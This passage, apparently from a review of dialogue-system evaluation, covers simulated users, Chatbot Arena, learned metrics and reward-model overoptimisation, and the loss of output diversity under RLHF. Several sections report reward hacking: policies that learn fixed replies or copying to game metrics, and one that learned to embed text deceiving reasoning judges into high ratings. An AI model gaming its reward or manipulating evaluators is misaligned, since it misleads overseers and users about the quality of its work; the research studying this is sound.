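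Studies from 2026 support that suspicion. One of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test for AI agents that serve users over several turns. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and rarely showed realistic frustration. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, which is a problem if they are used as raters.

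*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from the same test. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too weak on the hardest ones. Using a different language model to play the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer who relied on it could overlook problems that affect those groups.

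*MirrorBench* (2026) adds that simulated users can be wordy, slip out of their role and lose track of what they are supposed to want. They can still be useful for training. Wu and colleagues' model improved with a simulated user and then did better with real people, but developers still need to test with real people themselves.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena attracts real users, so it doesn't need simulated ones. Visitors compare two models without seeing their names. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that the votes determine each model's rating on a public leaderboard. Visitors ask their own questions and take part in the conversation they judge, but they still give one overall preference and may be unable to check the answer.

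The ratings come from the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, except that each chatbot gets one number where a reward model scores every reply. The leaderboard uses a scale familiar from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%. The organisers have also published ratings that correct for length and style.

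*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the Arena for letting a few companies, above all Meta, Google and Amazon in the period studied, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. The formula assumes that the results are a fair sample, but they are not if a company withholds its poor scores. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered several private versions of their own in the real Arena and found that choosing the best one gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

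Luck in the voting explains only a little of a 100-point gain. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of ten identical models would seem only about 10 points better than it is. Fresh votes after release would remove that error. The rest of the gain has to come from real differences between the versions, and a company that releases the winner has earned the higher score in the sense that Arena visitors do prefer it. But fresh votes wouldn't help a competitor that had only one attempt, or show whether people elsewhere also prefer the winner. A company that keeps choosing what Arena visitors like may end up with a model fitted to the prompts and formats popular there.

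## What happens when a system is trained against a learned score?

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) describes ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), the trained metric that followed the study of BLEU's failures on chatbot replies. Lowe and colleagues meant it for comparing chatbots. Others soon used similar trained metrics to train chatbots, and ran into problems that researchers have since measured in reward models.

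### Learning to rate replies

ADEM learned from 4,104 rated replies. For each of 1,026 Twitter conversations, crowd workers rated four replies from 1 to 5: two that retrieval systems had picked, one that a neural network had generated, and one that a person had newly written. ADEM predicts the rating with the formula

score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β.

c, r and r̂ are lists of 50 numbers that represent the conversation, the reference reply and the reply to be scored. A neural network already trained to predict the next turn of a conversation produces these lists. M and N are grids of weights learned from the ratings. The first term is large when the reply suits the conversation, and the second is large when the reply resembles the reference. The constants α and β put the result on the raters' scale.

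On 616 test replies, ADEM's scores correlated at 0.44 with human ratings, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2. Its average scores for the four sources of replies correlated at 0.95 with the human averages, though four points are very few. When Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM without the replies from one source and tested it on those replies, the correlation dropped to 0.13 on average, and to 0.03 for one of the retrieval systems. This is a serious weakness in a metric for new chatbots, and a worse one in a reward, because a policy's replies change with every training update.

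### Sentences in reverse

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested ADEM on Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average, then altered or replaced those replies.

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Original reply | 2.75 |
| Original with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Only the nouns of the original | 2.73 |
| Reply from a barely trained chatbot | 2.64 |
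| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

Nearly everything scored close to 2.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. Reversing the words did not change the average score, and a stock greeting scored more than a standard deviation higher than the real replies.

Lowe and colleagues had noticed that ADEM's scores stayed too close to the average, and attributed this to training it with squared error. Squared error penalizes large errors heavily, so a model with little information does best by predicting a score near the middle. Sai and colleagues add a second explanation. For a given conversation and reference, ADEM's score is a linear function of r̂, the vector that represents the reply, so a reply whose vector lies halfway between those of two others gets a score halfway between theirs. Accepting an invitation and declining it can both be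 good replies. If ADEM scores both highly, it must also give a high score to any reply whose vector lies between theirs, even if that reply makes no sense.

Sai and colleagues chose these alterations by hand and did not train a system against ADEM, so their results show that ADEM gave some nonsense high scores, but not whether a system trained against it would learn to produce such nonsense.

### AutoJudge as a reward

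Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) used a trained metric, AutoJudge, as a reward in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*. A live chatbot has no reference reply to compare with, so AutoJudge leaves out the reference term in ADEM's formula and scores the reply only against the conversation.

The researchers had five dialogue systems each produce 100 ten-turn self-chats. Three crowd workers rated each of the 5,000 turns from 1 to 5. The workers often disagreed, with a median correlation of 0.40 between pairs. AutoJudge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the combined ratings, and 0.54 on a system the researchers had left out of training. By this measure it was better than ADEM at judging unfamiliar systems.

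Deriu and Cieliebak first used AutoJudge to choose among replies. Each of the five systems proposed a reply, and the reply that AutoJudge scored highest went into the conversation. People rated these conversations 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single system. The gain is modest, and they report no significance test.

When a policy was trained to raise AutoJudge's score, the return (the total predicted rating of a dialogue) rose from 21.74 to 37.41 over 80 episodes, but the dialogues became "often incoherent or completely useless". AutoJudge tended to give high scores to empty replies, repetition, and a single reply used for everything.

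Deriu and Cieliebak think the training data caused the problem. It came from finished dialogue systems, which rarely write replies that bad, so AutoJudge had learned to tell their better replies from their worse ones but had no examples of the failures a policy produces during training. Re-ranking avoided the problem because every candidate came from a finished system. When they added artificial bad replies to the training data, AutoJudge's correlation with human judgments fell to 0.50, and the reinforcement learning did not improve.

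This short report describes the bad dialogues without counting them or asking people to rate them. The researchers called the outcome an open question and suspected that the dataset was too small.

### One reply for every conversation

Three years later, Deriu, Cieliebak and two colleagues turned this failure into a test by training BlenderBot against several metrics to see what it would learn (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022, *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*). None of the metrics needs a reference reply. One version of USR measures how predictable the reply's words are, another estimates whether the reply belongs to the conversation, and a third combines the two. MAUDE was trained to tell real replies from false ones, and ATT was trained to tell human replies from a machine's. BlenderLM uses BlenderBot's own word probabilities.

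Some policies ended up copying parts of the conversation, some gave the same reply to everything, and some filled a template with words from the conversation. A policy trained against MAUDE wished the other speaker luck and asked what kind of car they got, whatever the conversation was about.

The table shows average scores on PersonaChat, a collection of get-to-know-you chats. "Copying" means repeating the whole conversation back, which the researchers tried separately.

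| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | People's replies | Learned strategy | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, belongs to the conversation | 0.61 | 0.927 | 0.977 (fixed reply) | 0.925 |
| USR, predictable words | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.852 (fixed reply) | 0.794 |
| USR, combined | 0.59 | 7.51 | 7.54 (copied parts) | 8.93 |
| ATT | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.813 (fixed reply) | 0.000 |
| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.951 | 0.933 (fixed reply) | 0.898 |
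| BlenderLM | 0.27 | 0.153 | 0.250 (fixed reply) | 0.223 |

The experiment covered six scores and three collections of conversations. In 15 of the 18 combinations, the learned policy scored higher than human replies. The USR version that agreed best with raters on PersonaChat still gave 0.977 to a policy that said the same thing every time.

A training run that ends without obvious exploitation doesn't prove that the score is sound. USR's combined score seems to have held up best under training, since the policy barely outscored people on it, but simple copying would have scored much higher and the policy had not learned to do it.

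These results are worst cases, however. Deriu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and kept the run with the highest reward in order to expose flaws. A developer who stopped training earlier might have produced a better chatbot than the original.

### Measuring the turning point

Finding out when to stop optimising requires measuring quality at many points, which is expensive with human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's replies against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model, whose scores they did not use in the optimisation.

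One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When one of the small models chose the answer, best-of-10 gave the correct one, a sponge, and best-of-100 gave a sentence about a tornado. Between the two, the small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. At best-of-30,000 the answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is evidently not a perfect judge either.

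Averaged over many prompts, the results follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Both α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Broadly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how soon it turns down. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, a 2025 paper, treats this expression as an upper bound.)

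In best-of-n sampling, the slope of the gold reward, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β, where the reward peaks at α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

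In this example, best-of-4 already achieves almost two-thirds of the possible gain, while best-of-60,000 does little better than best-of-4. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The fitted constants differ between the two methods, and reinforcement learning needs far more divergence both to improve the replies and to make them worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later test up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

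They also explain why the gold reward falls instead of merely levelling off. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus random noise, and the noise varied as much as the quality, then true quality would rise on average half as much as the score, but it would not fall. They attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. Deriu and Cieliebak had proposed the same explanation for AutoJudge.

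### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They assume that the true rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt.

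The term with M has an intuitive explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and carry no information about the rest. For large N, the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, so even perfect use of the data can't yield a much larger gain. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of M.

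To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward models, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so those runs can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms. With the larger models and noise-free labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M.

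This fills a gap in the 2022 results and supports their early √KL rise. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

### Do better scorers hold up?

Pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem, though a much stronger model might. The early failures involved small networks, ADEM and AutoJudge, trained on a few thousand ratings, while modern reward models start as language models trained on a vast amount of text. But USR, MAUDE and all the reward models in the 2022 study also used pretrained language models.

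In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) compared UniEval, a trained metric with about 800 million parameters, with several language-model judges. They made up to 20 poor replies for each conversation by scrambling the words, repeating the previous message, substituting stock phrases or adding a speaker's label. The table shows how often, in everyday conversations, the poor reply scored at least as high as the original. A "direct" judge gives one rating from 1 to 5. A "weighted" judge averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the language model assigns to it.

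| Scorer | Agreement with people (Kendall's tau) | All poor replies | Replies that repeat the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 23% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.51 | 17% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.56 | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 3% | 5% |

Stronger models helped. UniEval still failed most of the time on the copying that scored so well with USR, but GPT-4o rarely did. On a second set of conversations with longer replies, UniEval and both GPT-4o judges each failed only about 1% of the time.

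The two GPT-4o judges agreed with people almost equally well, yet the direct judge failed about three times as often. Part of the difference comes from ties, which are common on a five-point scale and count as failures in Vasselli and colleagues' analysis. In training, a tie is less harmful than a win for the bad reply, because it does not push the policy toward that reply.

A fixed list of poor replies is also a much easier test than a policy that can keep searching. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the harder test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was the 0-to-9 ratings given by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They used about 164,000 of these ratings to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then trained three language models against those judges.

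When judges gave ratings without reasoning first, most policies reached the top rating of 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge's ratings of every policy had fallen by the end of training. A larger judge led to a higher peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt brought its ratings closer to the gold judge's, but the policy still learned to exploit it.

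### What a KL penalty can do

Deriu and Cieliebak's published training objective had no KL penalty, and neither did the one in the 2022 study of trained metrics. A penalty might have prevented their most extreme results. Suppose the original BlenderBot would have given the fixed reply once in a million conversations, and that training on MAUDE, which scored this reply so highly, made the model always give it. The KL divergence from the original model would be ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this would subtract 1.38 points from the reward, more than the whole range of MAUDE's scale. On PersonaChat, the fixed reply scored only 0.089 higher than BlenderBot's usual replies, so the best policy under this penalty would use it at most exp(0.89), or 2.4, times as often as before, which is still extremely rare.

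This kind of penalty rules out strategies that are far from the starting model and only slightly better rewarded, but it doesn't correct the score. In the 2022 experiments on reward models, reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward at a given divergence with or without a KL penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty with their judges, but the policies still over-optimised.

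A developer still has to decide how much divergence to allow. Aouad and colleagues' law describes how that limit should grow with the data, but finding the right starting value requires checking the replies with something other than the reward model.

### Fresh preference data

If unfamiliar replies cause the problem, a developer can collect new comparisons of the policy's current replies and retrain the reward model. Su and colleagues' restaurant guide had already done something similar when it asked callers for feedback during training. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for RLHF. If the constants stay the same, splitting the distance d into k rounds adds βd · ln k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

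Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero when its divergence exceeded about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

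Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. More data helps by itself, but using only the latest round's comparisons still beat a single round by a wide margin, so fresh data also mattered.

The best results also came from restarting the policy from the original model in each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had over-optimised early often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Gao's estimate assumes that the policy moves further from the original model each round, so the experiment supports the benefit of fresh data more than it supports the exact formula. The experiment also used a policy with only 410 million parameters and no human preferences.

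### A fooled gold standard

One of Liu and colleagues' changes seemed at first to solve the problem. They trained judges to reason before giving a rating, using the gold judge's written reasoning as examples. Policies trained against these judges kept getting higher ratings from the gold judge, with a sharp rise after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When the researchers read more than 100 replies from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges and did so the same way every time. The replies didn't do what the user had asked, but they contained text that led a judge to rate them highly anyway. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this did not help. The same approach also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's output to a baseline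 model's about 90% of the time, which placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5.

By contrast, policies trained against judges that learned to reason without the gold judge's examples over-optimised in the usual way, and their gold ratings fell. One possible explanation for the difference is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its blind spots, so both overrate the same responses.

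This result limits what any gold-model experiment can show. Researchers can use the gold score to detect when a policy exploits a difference between the reward model and the gold model, but not when it exploits a weakness they share. The deceptive policy looked successful by the usual test because its reward and gold score rose together. Gao and colleagues had said that their design left out mismatches between the gold labels and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

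## Do reward models bring back bland replies?

Policies trained against MAUDE and similar metrics sometimes gave the same reply to everything. Neural chatbots already had a milder form of this fault in the mid-2010s, before anyone trained them against a learned score. They tended to answer "I don't know" to whatever people typed.

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. When they entered "How old are you?", the most probable reply was "I don't know", far ahead of "Twenty-five". Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but it and three other stock replies made up 32% of the network's replies.

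The training objective partly explains bland replies. Maximum likelihood training, which amounts to lowering perplexity, raises the probability of whatever line came next in the data. Real answers to a question about age include dozens of different numbers, so each number gets a small share of the probability. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so it gets a large share for each one.

The way the chatbot chose its reply explains the rest. It searched for the single most probable reply, which was often a stock phrase. A network that had learned the data perfectly and drew replies at random, in proportion to their probability, would say "I don't know" about as often as film characters do. Li and colleagues mentioned random drawing as an option but thought it better to fix the objective than to add noise to a poor one.

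### Subtracting a reply's popularity

Their fix uses mutual information, which measures how much two things reveal about each other. For a message S, the chatbot chooses the reply T with the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ · log p(T).

Here p(T|S) is the probability of the reply after this message, p(T) is its probability regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily the formula penalises replies that are common everywhere. When λ is zero, the formula is ordinary likelihood. The probabilities in this example are invented.

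| Reply to "How old are you?" | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.00 | −1.04 |
| "Twenty-five" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | 0.00 |

"Twenty-five" ranks above "I don't know" once λ is greater than about 0.30. The question makes "Twenty-five" 100 times as likely as usual, but makes "I don't know" only 2.5 times as likely.

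The subtraction also favours ungrammatical replies, because they have a very low p(T), so Li and colleagues applied it only to the first words of a reply. In a second version, they listed many probable replies and re-ranked them with the help of a network trained in reverse, to predict the message from the reply. The message is hard to predict from "I don't know", so that reply is ranked lower. This method is close to best-of-n sampling with a different score, and it helps only if the list contains something better. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) describes later methods that tried to make the list more varied. In both versions, Li and colleagues trained their networks on likelihood as before and used the new formula only to choose replies.

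The study measured variety with distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a chatbot's replies divided by the total number of words. A bot that answers ten messages with "I don't know" produces 30 words but three different ones, so its distinct-1 is 0.1. On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. An older system based on machine translation scored 0.351, yet judges preferred the re-ranked replies. More varied replies aren't necessarily better, since a bot that produced random words would score higher than both systems.

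Judges also preferred the re-ranked replies to the original network's, by a small margin. But the researchers had told them to favour replies that were more specific to the conversation, so the test couldn't show whether people like such replies better. The examples from the film data are mixed. To "How come you never say it?", the first version of the method gave "Because I don't want to hurt you" instead of "I don't know." To "I'm losing my grip", it gave "I'm the only one in the world."

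### A bot that says almost nothing

In the Meena study, Adiwardana and colleagues tested how sensible a bot can look without saying anything specific. Their GenericBot answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. DialoGPT scored higher on the average of the two measures, 51% to 35%.

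If raters only look for faults, the easiest way to score well is to say very little, and a reward model fitted to their ratings would also favor replies that say little. Asking raters whether each reply is specific helps, but a chatbot that told everyone the same sensible, specific joke could still get a perfect score. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how this can happen in reinforcement learning. The reward rises and each output scores well, but the outputs become less varied, which people can only notice by comparing many of them.

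### The same joke every time

Today's models rarely answer a request for a joke with "I don't know", but they may tell the same joke repeatedly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the one where the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. A person who asks for one joke may be perfectly happy with it, whereas older chatbots' "I don't know" let down each user individually.

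In an early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduces variety of this kind. They had models write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A third measure, of contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

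Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model for best-of-16 sampling. Summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as after supervised fine-tuning, or became more so, which suggests that the reward model alone didn't cause the drop in variety across posts. This evidence is limited, because best-of-16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, and the researchers did not report how varied its summaries of a single post would be. They also found that a heavier KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to its more varied starting model, reduced variety further.

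### Raters who like the familiar

Zhang and colleagues blame the raters. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and if raters share this taste, a reward model will learn it even if it fits their choices perfectly. *Verbalized Sampling* expresses the idea as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x),

leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt. Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives the reply. A positive α means that raters favour typical text. This is almost the reverse of Li's formula, which subtracted a share of a reply's log probability, although Li used its probability after any message and this formula uses its probability after the prompt.

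With this reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose two jokes are equally good, the starting model tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%, and α is 0.1. The more typical joke gets an extra reward of 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.04, so raters prefer it only 51% of the time. At β = 0.1, γ is 2 and the policy tells that joke 69% of the time. That share rises to 77% at β = 0.05 and 99% at β = 0.01. Without the bias, the policy would keep the 60–40 split at any β above zero.

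To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness and asked whether the more typical reply got the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A reply one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair got the higher rating about 59% of the time.

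However, equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and better-written replies may also be more probable, so the estimate of α could include some real quality. In four preference datasets, base models also gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This comparison did not control for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 chose the preferred replies instead of people.

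The estimate of α also has to be adjusted for reply length, because the researchers based it on the average log probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a 20-token joke, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of about 0.03, which gives a γ of 1.6 at β = 0.05. For a 200-token answer, γ would be only about 1.06. On these figures, raters' taste could noticeably narrow the range of a model's jokes but would narrow its essays much less. The formula also predicts that a heavier KL penalty preserves variety, contrary to what Kirk and colleagues observed, though their training may not have reached the theoretical optimum.

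### Equally good answers

A reward model could add to the problem by scoring equally good replies differently. If the starting model tells two equally good jokes equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 points higher, the best policy at β = 0.1 tells that joke 95% of the time.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected data that can test for such errors. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot users, with 15 replies to each, and had 25 people rate every reply from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models and four model judges, and with the perplexities of 56 language models. All three measures matched the human ratings less closely on replies of similar quality and on replies that divided the raters. They conclude that reward models fail to recognise when different answers are equally good, so training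 overvalues some of them.

That may be true, but the drop in correlation is weak evidence for it, because correlations usually fall when the things being compared differ less. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between score and quality is 0.89 when quality has a standard deviation of 1, but 0.51 when that standard deviation is only 0.3, even though the errors are no larger. A more informative measure would be how far apart the scores of equally rated replies are, relative to the β that a developer would use.

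The better-known part of the paper measures how similar models' replies are. It uses 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

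Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study had no adequate comparison. It compared its results with the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts, which is naturally low. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 when the replies answered the same prompt with different ideas. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated prompts as only a reference for the similarity scale.

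Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Their critique does not cover the reward-model results.

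### Variety lost before any reward

Much of the loss can happen before reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured variety at each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

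| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version had learned to imitate 2.3 million answers from just two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss of variety. But one of those models, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been through reinforcement learning, so some of the sameness may have come from an earlier reward. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage rewarded verifiable results, such as working code, so the 93% figure doesn't show how much variety would survive training against a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

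The study also shows a weakness of word-counting measures like distinct-n. On creative writing, an adjusted version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. Distinct-n was useful for detecting replies like "I don't know", but here its rise would have looked like an improvement.

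### Getting several answers back

Users can recover some variety by asking for it. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. On a four-point scale of variety, people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 with ordinary requests and 3.01 with this method. A plain request for a list scored nearly as high, at 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

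Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for an original metaphor reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, but did not significantly increase the number of ideas. These results show that trained models can still produce alternatives. They don't show which training stage made one answer the default, because a better prompt could help whichever stage was responsible.

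Other researchers want to change the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts only if developers tune it carefully. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability, so an answer earns less as it becomes more common. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 then balance when their probabilities are proportional to those rewards, at about 53% and 47%.

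This is difficult to apply to a reward model because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 would give shares of 86% and 14%, while the equivalent rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give almost equal shares. A developer would first have to decide what a reward of zero means. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also blames training that only maximises expected reward. It proposes instead training the policy to produce different modes, or kinds of response, while keeping quality high.

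### When sameness is useful

For many questions, people want the same answer every time. Someone who asks twice about the maximum dose of a medicine should not get two different figures. Even in small talk, Adiwardana and colleagues counted a reply as not sensible if it contradicted the bot's earlier remarks, such as saying it disliked films after saying it liked science fiction.

Some of the lost variety also consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. Less than 10% remained on one programming test, so nearly all the missing variety had been wrong code. On mathematics 57 to 64% remained, and on a test of following formatting instructions 83% did. Creative writing can't be checked for correctness this way, but a model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even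 though the stories had become much more alike.

Sameness mainly hurts people who need several answers. A writer who asks for ideas may get five versions of one idea, and a developer who uses best-of-n has less to choose from. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. Sameness is more worrying on contested questions, where Think lost 78% of its variety on one test. But Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which points of view had disappeared, and answers that are worded differently can still express the same opinion.

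### Testing the reward model by itself

To show that the reward model is responsible, a researcher would have to change only the reward and keep the starting model, the prompts and the optimiser the same. Neither Kirk's team nor Karouzos's did this. Jiang's data would allow a first test without training a policy. For each prompt, a researcher could start with equal weights on the 15 replies, then reweight them by exp(r/β), as the best policy under a KL penalty would. They would do this once with a reward model's scores and once with the average ratings from half of the raters, adjusting β until both versions score equally well with the other half.

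If the reward model's version concentrates on fewer replies, the reward model is adding sameness that its raters' judgements don't require. If both versions favour the replies to which a base model assigns the highest probability, even among replies of equal quality by some independent standard, raters' taste is a better explanation. Training real policies on the same two rewards would then show how much sameness the optimiser adds, and training a third policy with the same reward for every reply would show whether training alone reduces variety.

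## Do reward models bring back length bias?

RLHF often makes replies longer as well as more alike. The extra length helps if it adds useful content, but a reward model that favours length itself will train a policy to pad its answers. Older chatbot scores also depended on length, but they did not always favour longer replies. BLEU lowered a reply's score for being longer or shorter than the reference, and human raters have sometimes favoured longer replies and sometimes shorter ones.

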